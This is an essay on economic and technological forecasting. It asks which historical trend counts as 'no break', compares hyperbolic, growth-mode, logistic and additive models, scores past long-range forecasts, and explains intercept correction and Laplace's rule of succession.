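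Six of the ten large jumps happened between 1918 and 1987, while American income per person was growing at its usual 2% or so a year, and none produced a visible step in income. This may be because the direct savings are small. If people spend 0.1% of their income on something and it suddenly becomes free, they save the equivalent of about eighteen days of ordinary growth. The gain can be far larger if a lower price creates new uses, as it did for computing, but new uses take years to develop and so appear as a change in the growth rate.

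The transatlantic telegraph is probably the strongest candidate for an exception, because it let merchants in London and New York trade on the same day's news instead of news more than a week old. The investigation did not measure the value of this faster news.

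## Which stretch of the past should count as the trend?

The Great Eastern was 416 years early on one curve and 11 years early on another, although both curves used the same ships. Forecasters of income and output face the same problem on a larger scale. "No break" means that some pattern will continue, so the phrase is meaningless until the forecaster says which one. A forecaster who studies rich countries over the past 150 years finds income per person growing at about 2% a year, and would call 30% a year an unprecedented break. One who studies the whole world over the past 10,000 years finds that growth has sped up enormously, and might expect it to speed up again.

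### Three curves through the same points

Kuznets suggested a demonstration. Take American national product from 1870 to 1940, fit three standard curves to it, and extend each to 1980. All three curves let growth slow down, but in different ways:

- In a *logarithmic parabola*, the growth rate falls by the same amount each year.
- In a *Gompertz curve*, it falls by the same percentage each year.
- In a *logistic curve*, it falls as output rises, and reaches zero when output reaches a ceiling.

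A rough version of the exercise draws each curve through the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of output in 1870, 1905 and 1940. The table also includes a constant-growth curve drawn through the 1870 and 1940 estimates.

| Curve | Output in 1980 as a multiple of 1870 |
|---|---|
| Logistic | 13 |
| Logarithmic parabola | 14 |
| Gompertz | 17 |
| Constant rate | 34 |
| Actual output | 43 |

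American output nearly quadrupled in the first thirty-five years but grew only about 2.4-fold in the next thirty-five. Extending the first three curves makes that slowdown permanent, and the parabola turns downwards after about 1982. A forecaster who regarded the Depression as a shock would have given the slowdown less weight and made a closer forecast, though still too low. Kuznets thought that without a tested theory of growth, we would need a great variety of data to tell which curve is right, and there are too few societies like ours to supply it.

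Choosing which years to extrapolate from is as hard as choosing which curve to fit. In the Hudson Institute essay that recommends extrapolation, Kahn imagined a country that had grown at 2% a year for a long time and at 6% for the past ten years. Over the next thirty years, its output would grow 1.8-fold at the old rate, 5.7-fold at the new one, and 3.2-fold at the midpoint of 4%. Kahn thought the choice should depend on what had caused the acceleration, which might be a temporary special situation, catching up with richer countries, or a fundamental change.

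If a country is growing fast because it is catching up, its distance from the richest countries helps to show how long that growth could last. If the richest countries grow at 2%, a country with a third of their income could grow at 6% for almost thirty years before it caught up, but one with 80% of their income would catch up in about six. The ten-year growth record would look the same in both countries. Kahn warned that analysts can usually find a justification for whichever baseline they choose, though he added that the justification is often sound.

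### Growth that rises with size

World output presents the same choice over a much longer period. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 2,000 years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They evidently chose the day as a joke, as Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, but the curve did fit the past. In it, the growth rate depends on size:

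growth rate of x = s·x^B

If B is 0, the growth rate is the constant s and x grows exponentially. If B is greater than 0, growth gets faster as x gets larger, and x reaches infinity after a finite time of

1/(B × current growth rate)

With B at 1 and growth of 2% a year, that is fifty years. The world in fact has a little over 8 billion people in 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by more than half.

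Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave the curve an economic explanation. His simplest model makes two assumptions:

1. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everybody can use an invention, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people.
2. Technology limits population, because people multiply until income falls back to a fixed low level.

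Together they imply that the growth rate of population is proportional to population, so B is 1. Using estimates from one million BC to 1990, Kremer found that the growth rate rose by about 0.52 percentage points for each extra billion people. At that rate, the 1990 population of 5.3 billion should have been growing by 2.8% a year, and would have become infinite by about the end of 2025. Population had actually grown by 1.8% a year in the 1980s. Kremer did not expect population to explode, because in a fuller version of the model rising income eventually leads people to have fewer children.

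Kremer also tested the idea with evidence that does not depend on the shape of a curve. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, the sea cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island from one another. By 1500 the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and mainland Australia 0.026. The Tasmanians had lost the ability to make bone tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. The four regions that still had people ranked in the same order in technology as in land area, which would happen by chance one time in 24. This supports the idea that more people produce more inventions, although larger landmasses also had more plants and animals worth domesticating.

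Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied the equation to world output and added random shocks, so that an epidemic could delay an invention by centuries. He put B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, using output estimates from 10,000 BC to 2019. In the model, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the chance that it never does is about one in 10^69.

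Growth theory gives this result some support. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If it doubles everything except technology, output doubles, and if it doubles technology too, output quadruples. With four times as much output to reinvest, the economy adds four units of each input in the next generation, up from one. Each input triples, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, from 4 to 36. Economists usually avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, as Robert Solow did in the 1950s. Roodman objects that such models produce steady growth only because economists build it into their assumptions.

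He did not believe output could become infinite. He read the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest. In one simulation, he let growth use up natural resources, and output collapsed instead of exploding.

The early data are poor. Until about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so economists estimate output mainly from population. The estimate of $1.6 billion for 10,000 BC is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population estimates both Kremer and Roodman used, admitted that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

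The model also fits recent history poorly, where the data are best. Roodman compared each output figure with the model's forecasts from earlier figures. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulated paths, and the four figures since 1990 were all low relative to the forecasts. With B at 0.55, a curve that reaches infinity in 2047 must grow at a yearly rate of about 1.8 divided by the number of years left, which is 6.5% in 2019 and nearly 9% in 2026. World output grew by about 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019 and has grown more slowly since.

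### Rare changes of speed

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, read the same history as a few long periods of steady growth, which he called *growth modes*. In its simplest form, his model is a sum:

x(t) = a₁·e^(g₁t) + a₂·e^(g₂t) + a₃·e^(g₃t)

Each term grows at its own constant rate. A faster term starts out too small to notice, then overtakes the others. The version he preferred adds a number that sets how abruptly each takeover happens.

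| Mode | Output doubles every | Largest part of output from |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

This version missed the data by 1.7% on average, compared with 10% for the best curve of the accelerating kind, but it also has more adjustable parameters. Each new mode was more than a hundred times as fast as the last. If the next change were similar, world output would double every one to three weeks. Hanson elsewhere calls these changes of mode meta-innovation, and in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* he counts only a handful so far.

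Kremer's population table gives some support to growth modes. In it, population grew by about 0.071% a year from 5000 BC, when farming was spreading, to AD 1, and by 0.073% a year from then until 1600. A curve with B at 0.55 would have growth about four times as fast in the second period, and one with B at 1 about sixteen times. Kremer's reported rates look like an acceleration because he started the first period in 10,000 BC, which lowers its rate to 0.037%. He blamed the periods of slow growth on the decline of Rome, the Mongol conquests and the Black Death. He may be right, but setting disasters aside after the event makes a trend seem to fit better than it does.

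Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* set off a long argument about these points. Roodman replied that the question is whether B is greater than 0, not whether it is 1, because any positive value eventually leads to infinity. The philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, called the accelerating curve a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit.

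Hanson's model has weaknesses too. Its account of the hunting era rests on two population estimates, about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million in 750,000 BC. In *Testing My Growth Model* he called the data on the earliest eras "pretty poor". A forecast of the next mode from two or three earlier changes is little better than a guess. His preferred version also implies that in 2020, halfway through the change from farming to industry, world output should have been growing by about 5.5% a year, a rate that was too high.

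Modern productivity data also show rare changes of speed, though much smaller ones. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, studied *total factor productivity*, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital. Economists normally assume that it grows by a constant percentage. These three found that it grows by a constant amount:

A(t) = A(0) + b·t

If American productivity was 1 in 1947, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. That was growth of 2.5% at first, 1.25% once productivity had doubled, and 1% after sixty years. The usual model assumes a constant percentage growth rate instead. Jones and colleagues estimated both models on the years 1947 to 1983 and extended them to 2019, and the constant-amount model came much closer to actual productivity. Across 23 countries, the usual model's ten-year forecast errors were 30% to 60% larger. Income per person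 could still grow by a steadier 2% because investment, schooling and the share of people at work also contributed to it.

Neither model could have predicted that the yearly amount would rise about three and a half times between the 1930s and 1950. Philippon's earlier paper, *Additive Growth* (2023), dated similar steps to around 1650, 1830 and 1930.

### A curve that flattens

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argued that natural growth never stays exponential. He used the logistic curve, which traces an S:

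x(t) = M/(1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

M is the ceiling, t₀ is the year when x is halfway to it, and a is the steepness of the rise. Far below the ceiling, the curve is almost the same as an exponential. When x reaches 10% of the ceiling, the matching exponential is only about 11% higher, so a forecaster can hardly tell the two apart.

Modis found that a logistic curve fitted American output since the 1920s about three times as well as an exponential did, and that output was close to the curve's midpoint. If so, output could never exceed about twice its 2013 level, and yearly additions would shrink from then on. But output has grown by more than 2% a year since 2013, and the additions have become larger. He also expected internet use to level off at 72% of people in the United States and 33% of people outside the United States and Europe. Both figures are now far higher. Growth must slow at some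 point, but when the data cover only the lower half of an S-curve, small errors in them can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

Modis had also listed milestones in the history of life and humanity, which Kurzweil used to argue that change is accelerating towards a singularity. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, found that the rate of these milestones almost exactly follows

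milestones per year = 2.054/(2029 − year)

This formula gives about one event a century around 1829 but two every three years in 2026. Korotayev thought change would more likely slow after 2029 than explode, but the formula can't show which will happen. The list of events is also doubtful, because people remember recent events better and divide them more finely.

The models lead to very different forecasts for the thirty years from 2026:

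| Pattern that continues | Record | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Constant amount each year | American productivity since 1947 | Productivity rises by a quarter |
| Constant rate | Income per person in rich countries, 150 years | Income rises by 80% |
| S-curve | American output since the 1920s | Output never passes twice its 2013 level |
| Growth modes | World output, two million years | Output rises sixfold, if no new mode begins |
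| Growth that rises with size | World output since 10,000 BC | Output becomes infinite in about 2047 |

All five are forecasts of "no break" from their own baseline.

### Why 2% growth must end

There is also an argument that steady growth cannot be the permanent pattern. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, compares two charts of world output drawn from the same data. The one that starts in 1950 looks like a straight line, and the one that starts in 5000 BC looks like a cliff. He then extends the straight line:

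1. Output that grows by 2% a year for 10,000 years rises by a factor of 1.02^10,000, or about 10^86.
2. Our galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time.
3. The economy would therefore have to produce about 10^16 times today's entire world output for every atom in the galaxy.
4. That is not credible, so growth of 2% must stop within 10,000 years.

Karnofsky calculates that if the economy kept growing at 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would need several of today's world economies per atom in the galaxy. Growth at that rate is only a few centuries old, so it must prove brief by the standards of human history.

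In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky responds to the objection that people can value things more without using more matter. He supposes that one second of perfect happiness is worth as much as a year of today's world output, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person who enjoys a whole year of such seconds. At 2% annual growth, the economy would reach even that total in about 9,150 years. He grants that this is not a mathematical proof.

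Energy sets a nearer limit. In *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Thomas Murphy calculates that if energy use keeps growing by 2.3% a year, in just over 400 years it will exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. By then waste heat would raise the planet's surface to the boiling point of water. Economies can grow faster than their energy use, and energy use per dollar of output has been falling by about 1% a year. Murphy argues that this cannot go on for ever either. If half the economy depended on physical resources that had stopped growing, their share would fall to 5% after a century of 2.3% economic growth and to 0.5% after two. Food and energy would then be almost free, which he thinks is impossible for necessities in fixed supply. This argument is weaker than the heat calculation, because spending on food has already fallen to a small share of income in rich countries,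 though scarcity of necessities would probably push the share back up.

These arguments show that the 2% trend must end eventually. They don't establish that it will end soon or how it would end. If it had to end within 8,200 years and every year were equally likely, the chance of its ending in the next thirty would be about 0.4%. If it had to end within 400 years, the chance would be 7.5%. Nothing in the physics makes every year equally likely, so these figures only illustrate how little the limits constrain a thirty-year forecast. Karnofsky lists stagnation, collapse and a burst of much faster growth as ways the trend could end. Faster growth would reach the same limits sooner. At 30% a year, output would reach one of today's world economies per atom in about 600 years.

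### Artificial intelligence and the choice of baseline

Disputes about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will raise growth far above 2% are often about which of these baselines to use. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year, which doubles it every 2.6 years. He compared the steady growth of the past 150 years with the acceleration over the past 10,000, and argued that one theory can explain both.

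For most of history, more output supported more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output. This loop made growth accelerate until people in richer countries began to have fewer children, so that extra output no longer produced extra inventors. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson points out that, on this theory, it is unsurprising that growth has not risen since 1880.

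AI could restore the loop in which extra output pays for extra inventors, because an economy can build more computers whenever it has the money, which it can't do with people. If machines could do everything that researchers and other workers do, the loop would return, and the 10,000-year record would be the better guide. If machines only help people to work, the number of people still limits growth, and the last 150 years are the better guide. The choice therefore depends on what machines can replace, and the length of each record isn't enough to decide it.

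In 2026, Charles Jones expected the remaining weak links to delay any such acceleration, so he disagrees with Davidson more about timing than about the final outcome. But some tasks, such as running slow experiments or winning people's trust, might always be weak links.

Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, places AI among smaller changes. He counts it as the latest of 14 milestones since people first controlled fire, similar in importance to the internet. He expects the next comparable milestone in about 2050 and thinks the complexity of human society is near its peak. The internet did not lift American growth above 2% for long, so on this view AI will not either.

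The size of the step therefore depends on which earlier events count as precedents. In Jones and colleagues' model, American productivity now grows by about 0.8% a year, and a step like the one between the 1930s and 1950 would raise that to about 2.9%, which would be remarkable by modern standards but far below 30%. In Hanson's model, a step like the one from farming to industry would make growth more than a hundred times as fast. Forecasters will use the first precedent if they class AI with electricity and the second if they class it with farming.

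Forecasters can give weight to more than one baseline. Suppose one of them gives a 95% chance to thirty years of 2% growth a year, and a 5% chance to twenty years of 2% growth followed by ten of 30%. Output rises 1.8-fold in the first case and about 20-fold in the second. The small weight on the long baseline leaves the most likely outcome at 1.8-fold but raises the average by about half, to 2.7-fold. That increase matters to anyone setting interest rates on very long loans or deciding how much to save.

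## How have forecasts that assumed no break turned out?

Nobody can yet score those five forecasts, but the years that many older ones covered have passed. A forecast that assumed no break can fail because a break came, because the forecaster chose the wrong growth rate at the start, or because people adopted an invention later than expected or not at all. Only a break counts against the assumption, so a track record means little until somebody has worked out why the forecasts missed.

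### A hundred inventions for the year 2000

Kahn and Wiener's book *The Year 2000* (1967) lists a hundred technical innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts from science and industry to grade each prediction as "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" or "What?", from best to worst. He counted a prediction as accurate if its average grade was "Okay" or better, and about 45 of the hundred met that standard.

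Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, compared that score of 45 out of 100 with the confidence Kahn and Wiener had expressed. They had written that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on the list. They had also called 25 "less likely" innovations even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means probabilities from 17% to 83%. The hundred likelier innovations must therefore have had probabilities above 83%, which makes 45 successes a very poor result. Muehlhauser granted that much of the wording was vague. He also noted that nobody had asked other experts in 1967 for their odds, so we can't tell how obvious the successes looked at the time.

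The failures had little to do with breaks. No world war or depression interrupted research between 1967 and 2000. Two of the four worst grades went to human hibernation, for days and for months, which nobody has found out how to do, and the collapse of the Soviet Union doesn't explain that. The other two went to cheap missile defence and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. American engineers tested nuclear excavation, but the government gave it up in the 1970s, so that prediction failed because the technique wasn't adopted. The four best grades went to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. An average grade doesn't show how many failures were merely late, because "Not Yet" and "Oops" both fall below the pass mark.

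Kahn and Wiener did better on the economy. American output per head grew 2.2% a year, to about $7,700 in 2000 (in 1965 dollars). This was well inside their range, though the range was so wide that it was hard to miss. They misjudged more than half the inventions but not overall growth, which fits the argument from smooth totals.

### Scoring 423 forecasts

A list of inventions by two enthusiasts may not be typical of long-term forecasts. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, scored a broader collection for the grant-maker that employed Muehlhauser. The forecasts looked at least ten years ahead and came from sixteen documents, including *The Year 2000*, the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth* and the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Her team extracted 769 forecasts, found out what had happened for 435 of them, and analysed 423 after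 removing outliers.

Forecasts based on trend analysis were more accurate than those based on expert opinion. This fits Granger and Jeon's expectation that simple trend curves would perform best over long horizons, even though breaks were certain to occur. All the methods beat uninformed guessing. Economic forecasts were the least accurate among the six subjects, which also included technology, population and energy. Forecasters were about as likely to predict events too early as too late.

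Mullins also found that forecasts for more than twenty years ahead were as accurate as forecasts for ten, but she allowed larger errors for longer forecasts. She counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, which gave a ten-year forecast a six-year window and a thirty-year forecast an eighteen-year window. Equal success rates under that rule mean that errors grew roughly in proportion to the length of the forecast. An earlier study by the same firm, limited to technology, had found long-term forecasts less accurate than shorter ones.

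Some of the successful forecasts were also easy, such as the one that most of the world's people would still live in Asia in 2000. Predicted events that never happened, such as human hibernation, have no date, so they can't be counted as early or late. Mullins did not record why forecasts failed, so her figures can't separate failures caused by breaks from those caused by wrong growth rates. They do suggest that adoption does not generally come later than predicted, at least among predictions that eventually came true.

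### Four wrong growth rates

Forecasts of quantities are easier to diagnose than forecasts of inventions, because a quantity forecast implies a growth rate that we can compare with the actual one.

| Forecast | Growth a year, forecast | Growth a year, actual | Error in the final year |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population, 1965–2000 (Kahn and Wiener) | 1.9% | 1.7% | 5% too high |
| US population, 1935–1990 (federal planning commission) | 0.5% | 1.2% | 34% too low |
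| US population, 1980–2020 (Keyfitz's example) | 0.6% | 1.0% | 13% too low |
| US electricity per person, 1973–1990 (*Statistical Abstract*) | 5.6% | 1.8% | About 85% too high |

The planning commission's projection assumed, in a "rider" that readers ignored, that birth rates would stay as low as they were in the 1930s. The biologist Raymond Pearl had earlier fitted a logistic curve to the American population and forecast the 1930 census total to within the census's own margin of error, according to Keyfitz (1984), in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*. Many people concluded that population forecasting was a solved problem. Then births fell, and during the 1930s new forecasts turned out too high within two or three years. Forecasters adjusted to the low birth rates just before births rose again, and their forecasts were persistently too low through the 1940s and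 1950s.

That rise was a real change of slope, because American birth rates had mostly fallen for more than a century. Forecasters had corrected for the previous surprise, and this made the next one worse. The commission's error was about three-quarters of a percentage point of growth a year. Keyfitz later examined about a thousand past forecasts and found a typical error for slow-growing populations of 0.3 points a year, less than half the commission's.

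Keyfitz applied that figure to a forecast of 0.6% growth for the United States and got a range of 255 to 323 million people for 2020, with a two-in-three chance of containing the truth. The census counted 331 million. No sudden event explains the miss. Part of it probably came from an immigration assumption that was already doubtful in 1982. The Census Bureau's projections then allowed for 450,000 net immigrants a year and implicitly assumed no illegal immigration. Keyfitz suspected that the Bureau left it out to avoid accusing the Department of Justice of tolerating lawbreakers. Net immigration has since averaged perhaps twice the assumed figure.

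After the baby boom proved their forecasts wrong, official agencies began to call their figures projections, but readers went on using them as forecasts. Keyfitz described a user who comes to the assumptions in the small print, gives up, and picks whichever final total looks reasonable. He wrote that such a user might as well choose from a set of random numbers. This goes further than Revelle's complaint that readers ignore the rider, because Keyfitz's user consults the projection only to confirm a guess.

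Some population forecasts held. When Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935, officials had forecast the number of pensioners up to the end of the century. Those forecasts were still not far out by 1984, since nearly all the future pensioners were already alive in 1935. Congress made little use of them. They implied about four workers for each pensioner, so each worker would have to pay roughly a quarter of a pension, or about $300 a year. The law set the highest contribution at $60, half of it from the employer.

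### Electricity that nobody used

The worst error in the table was also the most avoidable. Annual electricity use per American rose from 4,229 kilowatt-hours in 1960 to 8,902 in 1973. In 1975 the government's *Statistical Abstract* forecast 22,442 for 1990, which assumed that use would keep growing at nearly the same rate. Actual use in 1990 was about 12,000.

The oil embargo of 1973 had pushed up energy prices two years before that forecast appeared, and Keyfitz notes that people were already insulating their homes and replacing electric heating with gas. The forecasters either treated this break as a passing shock or did not consider it. The 1982–83 edition cut the figure for 1990 to 17,000, which was still about 40% too high, though 1990 was only a few years away. Keyfitz points out that the Swiss, who were richer than Americans and had cheap hydroelectricity, used about 7,000 kilowatt-hours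 each. A forecaster who had looked at other countries as well as America's own past would have seen that prosperity doesn't require 22,000 kilowatt-hours per person.

The forecast mattered because people built to meet it. Keyfitz thought it gave the utilities a strong argument for expanding, since officials treated the figure as a need the country had to meet.

In 2002, Paul Craig, Ashok Gadgil and Jonathan Koomey found a similar pattern in long-range forecasts of American energy use in 2000. Most of those made between 1950 and 1980 were too high. The forecasters had not foreseen how much the economy could raise its efficiency after the oil embargoes, and their ranges were much too narrow. Smil was harsher in *Energy at the Crossroads* (2003), judging that a century of long-range energy forecasts had failed with very few exceptions.

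### What the textbooks left out

Forecasters knew that breaks happened. In 1988 Fred Collopy and Scott Armstrong sent a questionnaire to a hundred people who had given talks at a forecasting conference, and 49 replied. They reported in *Expert Opinions About Extrapolation and the Mystery of the Overlooked Discontinuities* (1992) that 92% of those with an opinion thought abrupt changes in a series affected which extrapolation method would be most accurate. Only seasonal patterns and recent trends drew more agreement.

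Collopy and Armstrong then searched the indexes of 28 books on forecasting for words such as "discontinuities", "shifts" and "steps". Almost all the books ignored the subject, including Armstrong's own. One mentioned temporary disturbances but gave no advice on handling them, and another advised revising the model if a monitoring system detected a ramp. The books all came from Armstrong's library, and an index can miss things, but the library included many of the standard works. The two researchers said they could not explain why the subject was neglected.

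Keyfitz observed that a long-range population forecast takes twenty or thirty years to check, about the length of a career, so forecasters seldom learn from their own failures. Researchers have tended to compare methods by their average error on ordinary data. *TS-Fault* (2026), a benchmark that corrupts test data in four structured ways, found that among 21 forecasting models, those most accurate on clean data tended to be the most fragile. Large pretrained models ranked near the top on clean data but were the worst on corrupted data. Artificial faults are not the same as a war or a depression, but the result suggests that choosing models by their accuracy on ordinary data can favor fragile ones.

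Collopy and Armstrong built a forecasting system of 99 rules, eleven of which dealt with abrupt changes. Those eleven rules contributed to a substantial gain in accuracy on new data. Shifts in trend were harder to identify than shifts in level, even in past data. Two people who looked for breaks in the same series agreed 91% of the time about shifts in level but only 81% of the time about shifts in trend.

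### Shifts in the average

The standard theory of forecasting assumed that the forecaster's model matched the economy and that the economy's workings stayed constant. If both were true, forecasts would be right on average and long runs of large errors would almost never happen, but such runs are common. David Hendry and Michael Clements, econometricians who had spent the 1990s building a replacement, wrote in *Economic Forecasting* (2001) that the older theory did not address the issues that matter most to a forecaster.

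Their account starts from the fact that most economic models pull a forecast back towards a long-run average. A simple version is

x(t+1) = μ + ρ·(x(t) − μ) + e(t+1)

Here x might be a country's yearly growth and μ its long-run average. As in the unit root test, ρ is the share of any gap between the two that carries over into the next year, and e is the new disturbance. If μ is 3% and ρ is 0.5, a year of 5% growth leads to a forecast of 4% for the next year.

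Suppose that ρ changes to a new value ρ* and the forecaster does not notice. The forecast error is then

(ρ* − ρ)·(x(t) − μ) + e(t+1)

Growth is above its average about as often as below it, so these errors mostly cancel out over time. Now suppose that μ changes to μ*. The error becomes

(1 − ρ)·(μ* − μ) + e(t+1)

The first part has the same sign every year. If average growth drops from 3% to 1%, the forecast is one percentage point too high each year, on average, until somebody changes the model. Clements and Hendry therefore blamed forecast failure mainly on shifts in averages, which they called *location shifts*, and much less on errors in the finer details of a model. When x is a growth rate, as here, a location shift is a change in the slope of the trend.

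The failure to forecast the financial crisis of 2008 fits this account. Hendry and Mizon (2012) pointed out that almost none of the large economic models central banks relied on forecast the crisis or the recession that followed. They argued that understanding how an economy works is essential for advising on policy but does not guarantee accurate forecasts. After a location shift, even a good model keeps forecasting a return to the old average.

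### Correcting after the break

Clements and Hendry's remedy is to add the latest forecast error to the next forecast, which economists call *intercept correction*. Suppose growth has averaged 3% for years and drops permanently to 1% in period 2. For simplicity, assume that ρ is zero and there are no random disturbances.

| Period | Actual growth | Uncorrected forecast | Error | Corrected forecast | Error |
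|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 0 | 3% | 0 |
| 2 | 1% | 3% | −2 | 3% | −2 |
| 3 | 1% | 3% | −2 | 1% | 0 |
| 4 | 1% | 3% | −2 | 1% | 0 |

The uncorrected forecaster misses by a total of six points and the corrected one by two. Both make the same mistake in period 2, because until then there is no error to correct. If the drop was only a passing shock and growth returns to 3% in period 3, the corrected forecaster predicts 1% for that period and misses by a total of four points, while the uncorrected one misses by two.

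Ordinary yearly disturbances make it harder to decide whether to correct a forecast after a shift. Suppose these disturbances have a standard deviation of σ and the average shifts by δ. The mean squared error of the uncorrected forecast after the shift is σ² + δ². The corrected forecast removes δ but carries last year's random disturbance into this year, so its mean squared error is 2σ². Correction therefore lowers the mean squared error only if the shift is larger than a typical disturbance. A correction reduces the bias of a forecast but may make its errors more variable. Clements and Hendry described this trade-off in 1996, according to *postshock* (2026), which presents a tool for forecasting after such events.

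A forecaster can hedge by averaging the corrected and uncorrected forecasts. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) proposes weighting the two by their recent errors, so that a correction loses influence if it stops helping. The review *Forecasting* (2020) describes a related remedy, which is to forecast the change from the latest value so that the old average drops out. The simplest version is the *random walk* forecast, which predicts that next month will be the same as this month and is often hard to beat with more elaborate methods.

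These remedies suit forecasters who publish often. A central bank that revises its forecast every quarter can recover soon after a shift. In the table, a forecast made before the drop would have put total growth over the four periods at 12 points, but the actual total was 6. Correction would not have changed that forecast, because it was made before the first error appeared. Similarly, a thirty-year projection made before a break is already in use when the first error appears. Revising it and changing the plans based on it can be slow, as the American electricity forecasts show.

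### Tests from 2026

Recent experiments confirm how much depends on when the break falls. Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026), in *SynForecast*, generated artificial monthly series of 144 months, then made copies identical except for one sudden change of level, three times the usual size of the series' variation. Three methods forecast the last eighteen months of each version:

- A seasonal method that repeats the values of the past year was unaffected unless the break fell within that year.
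- A smoothing method that uses the whole history paid a small price for any break at least six months old, and coped with a six-month-old break far better than the others.
- A neural network that saw only the latest eighteen months was almost unaffected by older breaks and badly thrown by those inside its window.

One of the tested positions put the break inside the eighteen months to be forecast. The two versions of the series were identical until then, so no method could have told them apart. The test is clean, but it used only simulated data, and Sprangers and colleagues work for the company that develops the software.

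*4Cast Lab* (2026) reports a test of models tuned on American unemployment up to early 2010 and scored on a later period that includes the jump of April 2020. One month ahead, no method beat the random walk by more than 1%. Twelve months ahead, a standard automatic method did 40% worse than the random walk, and the models that had looked best on the earlier data did 9% to 35% worse, although none of the differences was statistically significant. When a series can jump like that, a model's accuracy before the jump is a poor guide to its accuracy through it.

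Forecasters underestimated the surge in American inflation in 2021. Consumer prices rose at an average annual rate of 6.93% that year. The Congressional Budget Office's estimates for the year averaged 2.65%, and those in a survey of professional forecasters averaged 3.89%, even though forecasters kept updating them during the year. Stevanović (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, attributes the errors to the data forecasters had learned from, which came mostly from decades of low and stable inflation. Tests for breaks could not have helped in December 2020, because they only detect breaks in existing data.

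Stevanović corrects forecasts using the errors from an earlier break of the same kind. He ran a simple model on the years before 1978, recorded how far it underestimated inflation over the following twelve months, and added those errors to its forecasts for 2021. The corrected forecasts averaged 6.83%, almost exactly right. Older people seem to have made a similar correction from memory. In February 2021 the typical American over 60, who had lived through the inflation of the 1970s, expected 4% inflation over the coming year, while the typical person under 40 expected 3%.

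The accuracy is partly due to hindsight, since the paper appeared five years after the event and Stevanović concedes that his choice of 1978–79 was partly arbitrary. He did use the 1970s as his model in May 2021, but prices were already rising fast by then. In 2010, when prominent economists and investors warned that the Federal Reserve's bond purchases could cause inflation, a forecaster who made the same correction would have predicted far too much inflation. The method also needs an earlier episode of the same kind, such as the oil shocks, so it can't help with an unprecedented break.

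## Can a probability be put on a break that has never happened?

For an unprecedented break, forecasters have no earlier episode like the one Stevanović used to correct his inflation forecasts. They know only how long the world has gone without the event. If it has not happened in 100 years of records, dividing the number of occurrences by the number of years gives a probability of zero. That certainty is unjustified, since the same method would make anyone who had watched three sunrises certain of a fourth.

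A century without an event is evidence against a high *hazard rate*, the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. If the rate were a constant 5%, only about one century in 170 would pass without the event. At 3%, about one in twenty would, so by the usual 5% threshold, 100 quiet years put the 95% upper bound at about 3% a year. But a rate of 3% a year means a 60% chance over thirty years, and every lower rate, down to zero, fits the record better. To choose a figure between zero and 60%, a forecaster has to decide how plausible each rate was before the century began. Bayesian statisticians call this judgment a *prior*.

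### Laplace's rule and its rivals

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace suggested treating every yearly chance p, from 0 to 1, as equally plausible at the start. After n quiet years, each value of p keeps a weight proportional to (1 − p)^n, the chance that it would have produced such a run. The weighted average is

chance next year = 1/(n + 2)

This *rule of succession* works as if the forecaster had seen two extra years before the record began, one with the event and one without. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, call it the oldest Bayesian account of such reasoning after Bayes's own. In a seminar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the philosopher Toby Ord presented it as a simple way to set a prior for unprecedented events.

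After 100 quiet years, the rule gives 1/102, or just under 1%, for next year. If next year is quiet too, the chance for the year after falls to 1/103, and so on. The chance of thirty more quiet years is therefore

101/102 × 102/103 × … × 130/131 = 101/131, or about 77%

which leaves a 23% chance that the event happens. Someone who kept the chance at 1/102 every year would get 26% over thirty years and 63% over a century, where Laplace's rule gives 50%. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* explains why the constant rate is a mistake. A forecaster who is unsure of the hazard rate should lower it as quiet years accumulate.

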